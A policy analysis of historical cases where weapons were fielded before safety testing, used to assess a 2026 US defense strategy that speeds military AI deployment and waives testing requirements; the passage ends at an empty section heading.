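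A model that summarizes target files in peacetime is close to the opposite case. Nobody has published its error rate, so the first serious test is likely to reveal something, and a mistake could kill people. Testing it for three months would leave the work to the current staff and software for that long, while the United States is not attacking anyone. An official who wants to skip the test would have to explain what China could do in those three months that it couldn't do otherwise.

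## What happened when urgency overrode weapons safety in the past?

American and British officials have put weapons into service before proving them safe, and some of the results took decades to appear. The best-documented cases range from nuclear warheads to armored trucks. In several, the threat was smaller than officials believed, and in most, the danger came from a shortcut that officials left in place after the emergency had passed.

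### The missile gap and the Polaris warhead

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Navy hurried to deploy Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could fire from underwater, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, years ahead of the original plan. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, although earlier estimates had projected hundreds.

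Designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory couldn't make the W47, the Polaris warhead, one-point safe. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at a single point would produce no nuclear yield. The designers needed more nuclear tests to solve the problem, but the United States had suspended testing in 1958 under a moratorium with the Soviet Union, so they added a mechanical safety device instead.

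According to Miller, Brown and Alonso's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987), corrosion stopped the device from completing its arming operation in many of the W47 warheads that inspectors sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore had to replace the primary, the part that starts the nuclear explosion, with one it knew to be one-point safe.

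The device was meant to prevent an accidental explosion, but in many warheads it would have prevented an intended one too. This is a clear example of the "always/never" problem, and it shows that an unproven safeguard can reduce military strength as well as safety. Soviet leaders presumably didn't know about the duds, so Polaris may have deterred them anyway, but it would have been little use if deterrence had failed.

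Miller and colleagues blame the moratorium, not the rush. They were Livermore managers arguing against further limits on testing, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but they have a point, because the designers would have run more tests if the government had let them. Still, the moratorium did so much harm only because the Navy would not wait for it to end. Accepting an unproven device might have been reasonable if the missile gap had been real, but it wasn't, and the country had more time than its leaders thought.

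Another weapon of the same period shows that a pause was possible. In 1958 the B28 bomb was ready for deployment when scientists found that their earlier tests of its one-point safety had not covered the worst case. The government drastically slowed production and delivery, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bomber force, suspended missions in Europe while international tension was high. Scientists then used data from an earlier test to switch production to a safer design.

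A delay of a few months for testing in 1961 would have kept a nearly useless version of the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, out of the arsenal. Two explosions at Los Alamos in 1959 had killed six people and revealed that the warhead's explosive was too sensitive. Scientists replaced the explosive during the nuclear testing moratorium and checked the new design with computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in it that they didn't test it when the moratorium ended in 1961, and the warhead entered service in April 1962. When they later tested it, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield. They redesigned it and successfully tested the new version within three months.

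These cases don't show that enough testing before deployment would have caught everything. Miller and colleagues write that there is "no such thing" as a thoroughly tested nuclear weapon, because each design usually underwent fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime. One-third of the designs that entered service after 1958 needed later nuclear tests to resolve problems, though the experts had considered them all adequately tested. Nuclear testing revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases.

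Some problems also affected many weapons at once. When scientists tested an aged B43 bomb after the moratorium, it produced only half its expected yield because they had underestimated how radioactive decay would affect its performance. Six other designs had the same weakness. This common-cause failure affected much of the arsenal and would have been hard to find by inspecting weapons one at a time.

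### Bombers in the air around the clock

The Strategic Air Command also worried that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. From 1958 it kept some of them in the air with live nuclear weapons. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* puts the number at up to 12 bombers, day and night. One of them circled over the base at Thule, Greenland, to watch an early-warning radar station, so that a failed radio link would not be mistaken for an attack.

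Airborne alert took bombs out of storage, where they were unlikely to be in a plane crash, and exposed them to fires, storms and midair collisions every day. In early 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already dismissed the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation as a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Accidents soon followed. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* gives the main facts:

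- In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One landed by parachute and the other broke apart on impact. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion.
- In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling plane over Palomares, Spain, and seven of the 11 crew members died. The high explosive in two of the four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. US crews took away about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants, and searchers recovered one bomb from the sea.
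- In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, killing one crew member. All four bombs burned, and the cleanup took four months.

The day after the Thule crash, the Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off the alert flights. Senior defense officials had been trying to end the program for several years, and the accident gave them the opportunity, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). Because of the accidents, Spain refused to allow nuclear flights over its territory again, and the United States had to accept Denmark's demand for prior consultation about nuclear flights over Greenland.

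The fear behind airborne alert was reasonable in the late 1950s, when bombers carried most of the US nuclear force and many sat at a few known airfields. By the mid-1960s, the United States also had missiles in underground silos and submarines, which were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. The Department of Defense lists the silo missiles as one of three reasons for ending airborne alert, along with the accidents and the rising cost. Those missiles had been in service for years before the crash at Thule, so the urgency that started the flights doesn't explain why they were still going on in 1968.

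### Sandia's campaign to fix older weapons

Less than two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske set his strict limits on accidental detonation. Most weapons already in service had been designed to looser rules. Engineers at Sandia burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave in a crash. They found that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity and that melted solder could reconnect a broken circuit. By 1972 they had developed predictable safeguards, the barriers and special arming signals that Weaver and Wolfgang describe.

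Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and required the new safeguards in all new designs. Older weapons were harder to change because the military already had them. In 1974 he and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, put their concerns in writing so that officials could no longer deny having been warned. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints what appears to be their letter. The letter lists the aircraft-carried weapons under review, including the B28 bomb and the W69 warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried. It says these weapons were being reviewed first because of the history of aircraft accidents and the frequency of incidents involving a switch that was supposed to keep bombs safe.

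The armed services opposed retrofits, arguing that their job was to be ready for war, that the weapons were safe enough, and that retrofits would take money from new weapons. Some of Sandia's managers also opposed them, partly because asking for retrofits would imply that the laboratory's earlier work was flawed. Officials ordered more studies, and Sandia's engineers gave hundreds of briefings over the next 15 years.

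The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel of three physicists (Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes), describes how slowly the work went. It quotes a 1985 presidential task group that found it "distressing" that the government had identified technical fixes in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system. The rest did not meet the limits Walske had set 22 years earlier.

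The SRAM-A missile worried the panel most. People had warned since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber, or another plane crashing into it, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In September 1980, a loaded B-52 caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from its weapons. The missiles stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed them after the safety concern became public. Taking the missiles off alert required only an order, so the slow pace of retrofits doesn't explain the 16-year delay.

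The panel thought even this was not enough. If the missiles stayed in reserve, the limit on their use would be lifted in a crisis, and crews would load them in a hurry when an accident would be especially dangerous.

Defenders of the old weapons could cite their nuclear safety record, but it is weak evidence that the weapons met Walske's limit of a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, by the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, correctly called the record "perfect" after 45 years. The Department of Defense lists 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with a nuclear detonation. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, the chance of a detonation could still have been as high as about one in 11 per accident. It could have been even higher for fully assembled weapons, because many of those in the accidents were not carrying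 the nuclear material they needed to detonate.

Until the late 1980s, designers could simulate an accidental detonation only in two dimensions. Three-dimensional calculations then showed that, for some warheads, an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than previously estimated. The panel wanted those who called a weapon safe to prove it, rather than rely on "lack of evidence that it is unsafe".

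In some cases, a safer weapon would have been less capable. In 1983 the government chose a conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, because a safer explosive was heavier for the same energy. To use the safer one, the Navy would have had to accept modestly smaller yields, a range perhaps 10% shorter, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and the panel expected arms control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. A safer missile with fewer warheads could then have flown farther than the existing one. The requirement that had seemed to rule out the safer explosive might therefore have lapsed within seven years of a design choice that would last for decades.

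According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, mainly by retiring old weapons and changing how crews handled the others. The Soviet threat was real throughout, but the retrofits would not have left the country undefended. The Pentagon chose to spend the money on new weapons instead, and justified that budget decision on grounds of readiness.

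### A wartime repair that outlived the war

The Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, is the clearest case of a justified shortcut that later killed people. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982. The nearest airfield British aircraft could use was on Ascension Island, almost 4,000 miles away. The Nimrod couldn't patrol as far south as the Falklands without refueling in the air, which it was not designed to do.

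The Ministry of Defence ordered the refueling equipment on April 13, and the first test flight was on April 30, according to the RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War*. Engineers searched museums and scrapyards for parts because there were no spares in stock. One refueled Nimrod stayed on patrol for 19 hours. The need was real and immediate, since Britain was already at war and no other aircraft could easily do the job.

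The war ended in June 1982, but the RAF kept the refueling capability and made it permanent around 1989. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod called XV230 refueled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later its crew got a fire warning from the bomb bay, and smoke soon entered the cabin, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The crew turned toward Kandahar but never reached it, and all 14 people on board died.

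Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, traced the fire to design flaws from several periods, not only 1982. They included a hot-air duct that dated from about 1969 and the permanent refueling equipment. Fuel had escaped and ignited on a hot part of the aircraft. A proper examination of the permanent equipment could have found the danger, and there were years of peacetime in which to do one.

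In the early 2000s, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which gave the RAF a second chance to find the danger. *The Nimrod Review*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a matter of filling out forms. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of his review on organizational causes, also examines warnings from 1998 about the fleet's airworthiness, and the years of cuts and reorganization that followed.

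This is a warning for both sides of the argument over foundation models. People had stopped looking for an existing fault because of a long record of use, which counts against treating existing systems as proven. But a safety case did not help either, because the people who wrote it had decided on its conclusion before they began.

### Buying the F-35 before testing it

The Pentagon rushed the F-35 fighter into production, ordering the first production aircraft in 2007, when only one test aircraft had flown. Engineers call this overlap of development and production "concurrency". In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting chief weapons buyer, called the decision "acquisition malpractice". He said officials had been too optimistic about computer simulation and had expected flight tests to find few problems.

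Flight tests of the F-35 found many problems. The manufacturer had to change aircraft it had already built, and early F-35s flew under limits on speed and maneuvers while testing continued. Operational testing did not end until 2023. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered about 1,000 aircraft.

Planners chose this schedule because older fighters were wearing out and they hoped early production would lower costs. No war required it, and the United States had other combat aircraft to fly in the meantime. The schedule led mainly to years of expensive repairs. It did not cause a disaster, partly because early flights were limited.

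A defender of fast AI adoption could fairly say that concurrency leads to less expensive repairs for software, because engineers can replace a model in every office within days but have to rebuild a jet by hand. But replacing a faulty model doesn't correct the mistakes people have already made with it, especially those nobody noticed.

### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

The best example in favor of urgency is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast from a bomb in the road. Roadside bombs were the leading killer of US troops in Iraq, where many soldiers traveled in flat-bottomed Humvees. Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 MRAPs in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007.

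Defense Secretary Robert Gates then made them his top priority. The Pentagon kept the requirements simple, ordered from several manufacturers at once and began production before testing was complete. It still ran the most important test, in which engineers set off explosives under the vehicles, and it dropped some designs that did badly. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* quotes Gates on the cost: "If you're in a war, it's all in." The program eventually bought 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion.

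The vehicles were tall and tended to roll over, and the first models were too heavy for many of Afghanistan's roads. In July 2009 Gates ordered 5,200 of a new version built for use there. But the armor protected the same soldiers who faced these faults, and their commanders soon heard about problems.

The number of lives the vehicles saved is much harder to determine. The Pentagon once estimated as many as 40,000. A year later, data released to USA Today suggested a little over 2,000 in Afghanistan, according to The Gazette. The higher figure is hard to believe because it is about six times the number of US troops who died in both wars. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reported that Gates said nobody could determine the true number, but that he had no doubt it was in the thousands.

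Ashton Carter, by then deputy defense secretary, said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, according to Breaking Defense (2012). He probably meant that they were 14 times less likely to die. Diplomatic Courier gives a casualty rate, counting both deaths and injuries, of 6% in MRAPs and 22% in armored Humvees. If 78% of people in a Humvee escaped unhurt, nobody could be 14 times more likely to survive in an MRAP. On these figures, troops in Humvees were about 3.7 times as likely to be killed or injured, which is still a large difference.

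The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan doubt that MRAPs reduced deaths at all compared with medium vehicles such as armored Humvees. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), they used restricted Army data to see how deaths changed when units replaced one type of vehicle with another. Moving infantry units from light vehicles to medium ones saved lives, at less than $7.5 million per life by their preferred estimates. Moving from medium vehicles to MRAPs brought no appreciable further reduction, though an MRAP cost $600,000, about three times as much as a medium vehicle. In a magazine essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they estimated that every seven medium vehicles saved one life in infantry units.

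Both results could be right. A heavy truck may protect its occupants from a given bomb without reducing a unit's total deaths if attackers build bigger bombs or turn to troops on foot, or if the truck cannot go where the unit needs to be. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had pushed for the vehicles, objected that the economists had relied on narrow data and had not examined what killed each soldier, according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). The economists replied that they had allowed for changes in troop levels and combat, and that counting deaths attack by attack would miss how people change their behavior.

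At the economists' threshold of $7.5 million per life, a $45 billion program would have to save 6,000 lives to justify its cost. That seems unlikely, given that fewer than 7,000 US troops died in both wars, although this leaves out the amputations and burns that the armor prevented. The economists' evidence suggests that the Pentagon was right to hurry better-armored vehicles to infantry units, but that vehicles with medium armor might have saved nearly as many lives for much less money. Even the best case for urgency therefore supports a narrower program than officials chose.

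### What separated the better outcomes from the worse ones?

The cases differ in four ways that seem to have mattered:

| Case | Threat already causing deaths? | Testing continued? | Limits on use? | Return to full requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W47 warhead | No | Not until 1961 | None reported | Yes, with a new primary |
| Airborne alert | No | Realistic accident tests came mostly after 1968 | Few | The program ended in 1968 |
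| Older nuclear weapons | No | Yes, at Sandia | Few on the SRAM-A before 1990 | After 16 years or more |
| Nimrod refueling | Yes, in 1982 | Very little | None after the war | On paper only |
| F-35 | No | Yes, until 2023 | Yes | Yes, in 2024 |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | Yes | Yes, during production | Few | Partly, with a new version |

When a threat is already killing people, a shortcut is easier to justify because commanders can count the deaths during each week of delay. Such a threat is also harder to exaggerate. Anyone could count the dead from roadside bombs, while the missile gap was a forecast about a secretive rival. Much of the case for speed against China is also a forecast. It may be right, but officials should hold it to a higher standard of evidence than a request from troops under fire.

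However, a real threat was not enough to make urgent fielding safe. The Nimrod had the strongest justification of any case here, but 14 people died on it because nobody properly examined the refueling system once the emergency was over. Testing was not enough either, because Sandia's engineers kept finding problems for 16 years but had no power to take a weapon off alert. The people who find a fault need either the authority to stop the system's use or quick access to someone who has it. Today's formal routes for urgent fielding try to provide this in different ways.

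How quickly people notice a failure also matters. When a mine-resistant vehicle rolled over, its unit knew at once. The W47's corroded safety devices went unnoticed until inspectors checked them, and a warhead that would explode in a fire shows no sign of the defect until there is one. A language model that leaves a fact about civilians out of a summary is more like the W47, because an officer can't tell from the summary alone whether anything is missing. Rushing such a model into use without regular checks is therefore riskier than it was with the vehicles.

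The cases also differ in who bore the risk. The soldiers who risked rollovers in the mine-resistant vehicles were also the people the vehicles protected. The villagers of Palomares, whose soil was contaminated, had no say in whether nuclear bombers flew over them. A shortcut in targeting also puts much of the risk on foreign civilians, so it needs closer outside supervision than a shortcut in armor.

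### The shortcuts nobody investigated

These cases can show how shortcuts in weapons programs go wrong, but not how often, because they are not a fair sample. Governments hold inquiries when aircraft burn or bombs fall on villages, but seldom when a hasty modification works. Suppose 100 programs take a shortcut and five end badly. If officials investigate all five failures but only one of the 95 successes, a historian who reads the six reports will find that five of the six shortcuts failed, although the true rate was one in 20.

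The Falklands War probably produced many successes of this kind. British engineers modified several types of aircraft in a few weeks in 1982, and most of that work never led to an inquiry. The harm caused by delay is also easy to overlook. The soldiers who died in Humvees between 2005 and 2007 died in separate incidents, and their deaths became a scandal largely because Gayl and a few others insisted on counting them.

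An apparent success can have a hidden fault. For 24 years, the Nimrod's refueling system looked like a successful wartime improvisation. If the RAF had retired the aircraft in 2005, the system would still look like a success despite the fault.

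## How can certification be shortened in an emergency, and does US policy do it that way?

The Pentagon already has formal ways to send equipment to troops before it meets every requirement, through risk acceptances and waivers. In a risk acceptance, a named official records a decision to use a system despite a known remaining risk. A waiver is permission to skip or postpone a requirement. If officials waive a test, they may never learn about a risk that somebody should have accepted or refused.

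### Who signs for a known risk?

Under MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard, and the rating determines who may accept it:

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The program manager |
| Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| High | The component acquisition executive, such as the Army's chief weapons buyer |

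The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) replaced the part of an older acquisition rule that named these officials. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the standard as excerpted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*.

Each signature covers one configuration of a system, in one environment and for one way of using it. If accident reports or users' experience later show that the risk is higher than engineers believed, an official has to accept it again. For a language model, an official would have to decide again whenever a new version came out or a headquarters used the model for a new task.

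The invented test of a targeting cell shows how the ratings might work. In it, 10 of every 1,000 model summaries left out a fact about civilians, and nobody noticed the omission before the strike. If one in 20 of those omissions led to a death, there would be one death per 2,000 summaries. Rated per summary, that probability is "Remote" on the standard's suggested scale, which makes the risk Serious. The scale is meant to cover a system's whole life, however, and a cell that writes 10,000 summaries would expect five deaths. That makes the risk High, so the service's chief buyer would have to decide whether to accept it. The analysts' omissions in the same example would cause two or three deaths, which is also a High risk, but nobody has to formally accept it.

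All these officials work on the buying side, so risk acceptance is not an independent check, but it does require a senior official to examine a particular hazard and sign for the risk.

### Routes for urgent equipment

The department's main emergency route is Instruction 5000.81, on urgent capability acquisition, which it issued in December 2019. It covers equipment that can reach troops in less than two years and costs less than the largest weapons programs. The steps are:

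1. A commander reports a gap that could cause deaths or the failure of a critical mission in a current or expected operation, and a higher authority confirms the need.
2. A program manager and the users compare possible solutions and choose one that can arrive in time.
3. Engineers develop the equipment and assess its performance and safety. They don't have to fix every fault first, even a safety fault. The official in charge consults the users, then decides which faults to fix and which risks to accept.
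4. The military produces the equipment, sends it to the units that need it and supports it in use.
5. Within a year of the start of regular operation, an official reviews whether to scrap the equipment, keep it only for the current operation, or turn it into an ordinary program.

The review in the last step could prevent another case like the Nimrod's.

Congress gave the secretary of defense a stronger power in the defense authorization act for 2003. If a lack of equipment has caused casualties, or is likely to, the secretary may set aside some laws on testing and contracting. Testers must still assess the equipment and report its shortcomings to whoever decides on deployment. But the law bars the procedure from making a shortcoming the deciding factor, so a commander can knowingly choose flawed equipment over none.

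The Army also certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it, in a decision called materiel release. The Army grants an urgent release at the request of a particular command, and only for a stated quantity and stated units. Army testers confirm that the equipment is safe enough for the purpose and describe what it can and can't do, and the receiving command accepts the remaining risks. A conditional release is for equipment that meets most of the requirements for a full release. The equipment's developer must submit a "get-well plan" that lists each shortcoming, how soldiers should work around it, and when the developer will fix it.

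Medicine has a similar route. The US health secretary can declare that an emergency justifies the use of unapproved products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then authorize one for a serious or life-threatening condition. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate, approved alternative is available. It can limit who receives the product and require reports of side effects. In March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients. It withdrew the authorization in June after evidence showed the drug was unlikely to help and could harm the heart.

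The emergency route for COVID-19 vaccines still involved large trials. Pfizer's had more than 40,000 participants, and the FDA wanted safety data on half of them for at least two months after their last dose. Much of the time saved came from running steps in parallel, such as manufacturing doses before the trial results were in.

The three emergency routes share six conditions, though they don't enforce all of them equally:

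| Condition | Urgent acquisition | Army urgent release | Emergency use of medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific need | A gap that threatens lives or a mission | A command's urgent request | A serious condition covered by a declaration |
| No adequate alternative | Officials compare solutions | Implied by the request | Required by law |
| A named signatory | The official in charge of the program | The Army's release official and the receiving command | The FDA |
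| Limits on use | The operation that needs it | Stated units and quantities | Stated patients and uses |
| Monitoring | Reports from the field | Reports from the units | Reports of side effects |
| An end | A review within a year | A full release or withdrawal | The end of the declaration, or earlier withdrawal |

Suppose a month-long test of a new tool would prevent four deaths on average by revealing faults. In a battle where ten troops a month die for lack of the tool, it is better to skip the test. If the fighting dies down and only one a month dies for lack of it, it is better to stop using the tool and run the test. Requiring a need and an end date confines the exception to the period in which it saves lives. Limits and monitoring reduce the deaths an untested fault can cause during that period.

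Even in medicine, emergency authorizations can outlast a public health emergency. The COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, but many of the FDA's authorizations continued under a separate declaration.

### The Barrier Removal Board and the 30-day rule

Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy instead told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The strategy doesn't require the board to identify an urgent need, consider alternatives, limit how people use the model, monitor the results or set an end date. The board may have internal rules on these points, but none are public. By early December 2026, the Department of War did not appear to have published any waivers from the board, so outsiders can't tell whether it has waived a duplicate form or a test of a targeting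 tool.

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, but this limit is weaker than it sounds. The law requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production, but a language model that the department buys as a commercial service would not normally count as a major weapon program. MIL-STD-882E, Instruction 5000.81 and the rule on who signs for risks are all department policy, not statutes. On paper, the board could waive both a test and the signature for the risk that the test would have measured.

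In August 2025 the department also moved Cameron Stanley's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which puts models into service, under Michael. The office had previously reported to the deputy secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). It includes the Responsible AI Division, which works to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. One under secretary therefore oversees the office that fields models, the division that promotes safeguards for them, and the board that can waive those safeguards.

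The 30-day rule requires Stanley's office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the department can deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth asked for the ability to move that quickly, which doesn't quite mean that every headquarters must switch models on day 30. But a company that wants more time for military testing may now be at a disadvantage when it bids.

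Thirty days is enough for a useful test of one narrow job if evaluators have prepared for it. An expert who needs ten minutes to grade a summary can grade about 1,000 in 21 working days, so ten experts can grade 10,000. That is more than enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one, and evaluators could reuse the analysts' results from an earlier test. But even 10,000 cases without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 1 in 3,000, and there would be little time to fix any problems found. The strategy does not require even a short test of this kind.

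The strategy also has no end date, and Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". Emergency routes are based on the assumption that the ordinary rules will return, but under this strategy they may never return.

### Fewer people to check the models

An emergency makes evaluators more valuable, because they have to find the worst faults in less time. But in May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services do most of the testing, but DOT&E gives Congress and the secretary an assessment independent of the program's managers.

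The Responsible AI Division is also short of people. It had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In February the department reported 378 uses of AI. The three staff were not reviewing every system themselves, because the military services and agencies carry out most of the plan.

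EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials told GAO the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganization. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing needs and to write a charter for the council that coordinates this work. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

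GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified operational risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Air Force officials said in their response that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. These ten cases can't represent all 378. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, and the council's long break began even earlier, so the January strategy did not cause these weaknesses, but Hegseth added a demand for speed to a system that already had them.

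Congress has asked for more evaluation, but on a slower timetable. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the department to form a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, nearly a year and a half after Hegseth set the 30-day rule. While Congress was debating the legislation, the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) warned that the bill would roll back some testing requirements and disclosures of what products really cost. The testing requirements help officials check whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible and suit the military's needs.

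### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, partly fills the gap. Besides reliability and robustness, its assurance terms include steerability (the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives) and controllability (the ability to monitor and correct a system). Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule helps safety because evidence about one version of a model is of limited use if a vendor can silently replace it with another.

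Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't say which office is responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. They are mostly right. Trump made the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence responsible for the standard test methods, but he did not say who must apply them before a model is used. A planned test range depends on funding from Congress. Trump also dropped the multi-layered reviews before deployment that the previous memorandum had required, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026).

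The White House memorandum sets out a careful process for waiving one of its contracting rules, but Trump set no similar terms for an agency that wants to skip a test. The rule requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system the military depends on. An agency that still needs such a company may grant an exception for a defined period of up to a year, with measures to reduce the risk and closer oversight. The head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. This process covers most of the six conditions.

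The civilian government already has a model for such terms. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement, but must give written reasons, track the waiver, report it to OMB and publish a summary. NSPM-11 directed officials to write rules for national security systems that are as consistent with these as appropriate. If those rules include the waiver terms, with secret details removed from the published summaries, they would fix much of what is wrong with the Barrier Removal Board.

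Autonomous weapons have their own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review most new kinds before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review. The 2026 authorization act requires the department to tell Congress about such waivers. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, but there was no public sign of one in early December. The directive governs weapons that select and attack targets, so a model that only summarizes a file for a human officer would probably fall outside it.

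### The case for the policy

Supporters of the board can point to years of accumulated rules. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more evaluation, still call the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue". The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.02* (2015) had already told officials to tailor regulatory procedures to the risks of the product. The services still require repeated security approvals, which suggests that many officials didn't do this, perhaps because someone who drops a customary step gets the blame if anything goes wrong. A board that takes responsibility for dropping such steps can break that habit.

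A second argument is that users find faults sooner than testers do. Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days and frequent updates. This suits language models in some ways, because they change often and do many jobs, so a single test before deployment is a poor guide. But the military learns from field use only about faults that people notice and report. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agency policies, including the Pentagon's, didn't require officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases.

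Vinh Nguyen, in his part of the article by Nguyen and Horowitz, gives the most favorable reading of the policy as a whole. He thinks contracts and in-house testing can ensure that an AI system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". He places accountability with commanders and agency heads, who already have authority over operations. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to write the assurance mechanisms into law and fund independent evaluation.

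Accountability gives commanders a reason to ask questions, but the memorandum's accountability clause mainly concerns free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention error rates. A commander can't sensibly accept a risk that nobody has measured. Under the Army's urgent release, testers tell the receiving command what the equipment can and can't do before the command accepts the risk. If the board waives the test, the commander has the same responsibility but less information.

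### When the exception becomes the rule

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's law school, argues that the January strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Under the older approach, a program had to meet the rules unless someone justified an exception. The strategy calls testing and security approvals "blockers", which puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to keep them. The commentary also warns that the strategy gives contracting officers more discretion while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing their number. Because contracts must now allow "any lawful use", the government has to do more of the risk management.

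The criticism of the strategy's design is persuasive, but nobody outside the department knows how the board has used its power. It may have dealt mostly with duplicate paperwork. The department could settle much of the question by publishing the number of waivers and the kind of requirement each one set aside, which would reveal little to an enemy.

A more recent order shows how the burden can shift. In a memo dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The threat is specific, since drones have been flying over US bases, and delay does cause harm that officials often leave out. Recording that harm would improve many decisions about AI too. But if officials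 have to write down only the risk of refusing a request, they will learn to approve requests. A fair form would record both the harm that delay might cause and the harm that the equipment might cause.

### Which relaxations make sense?

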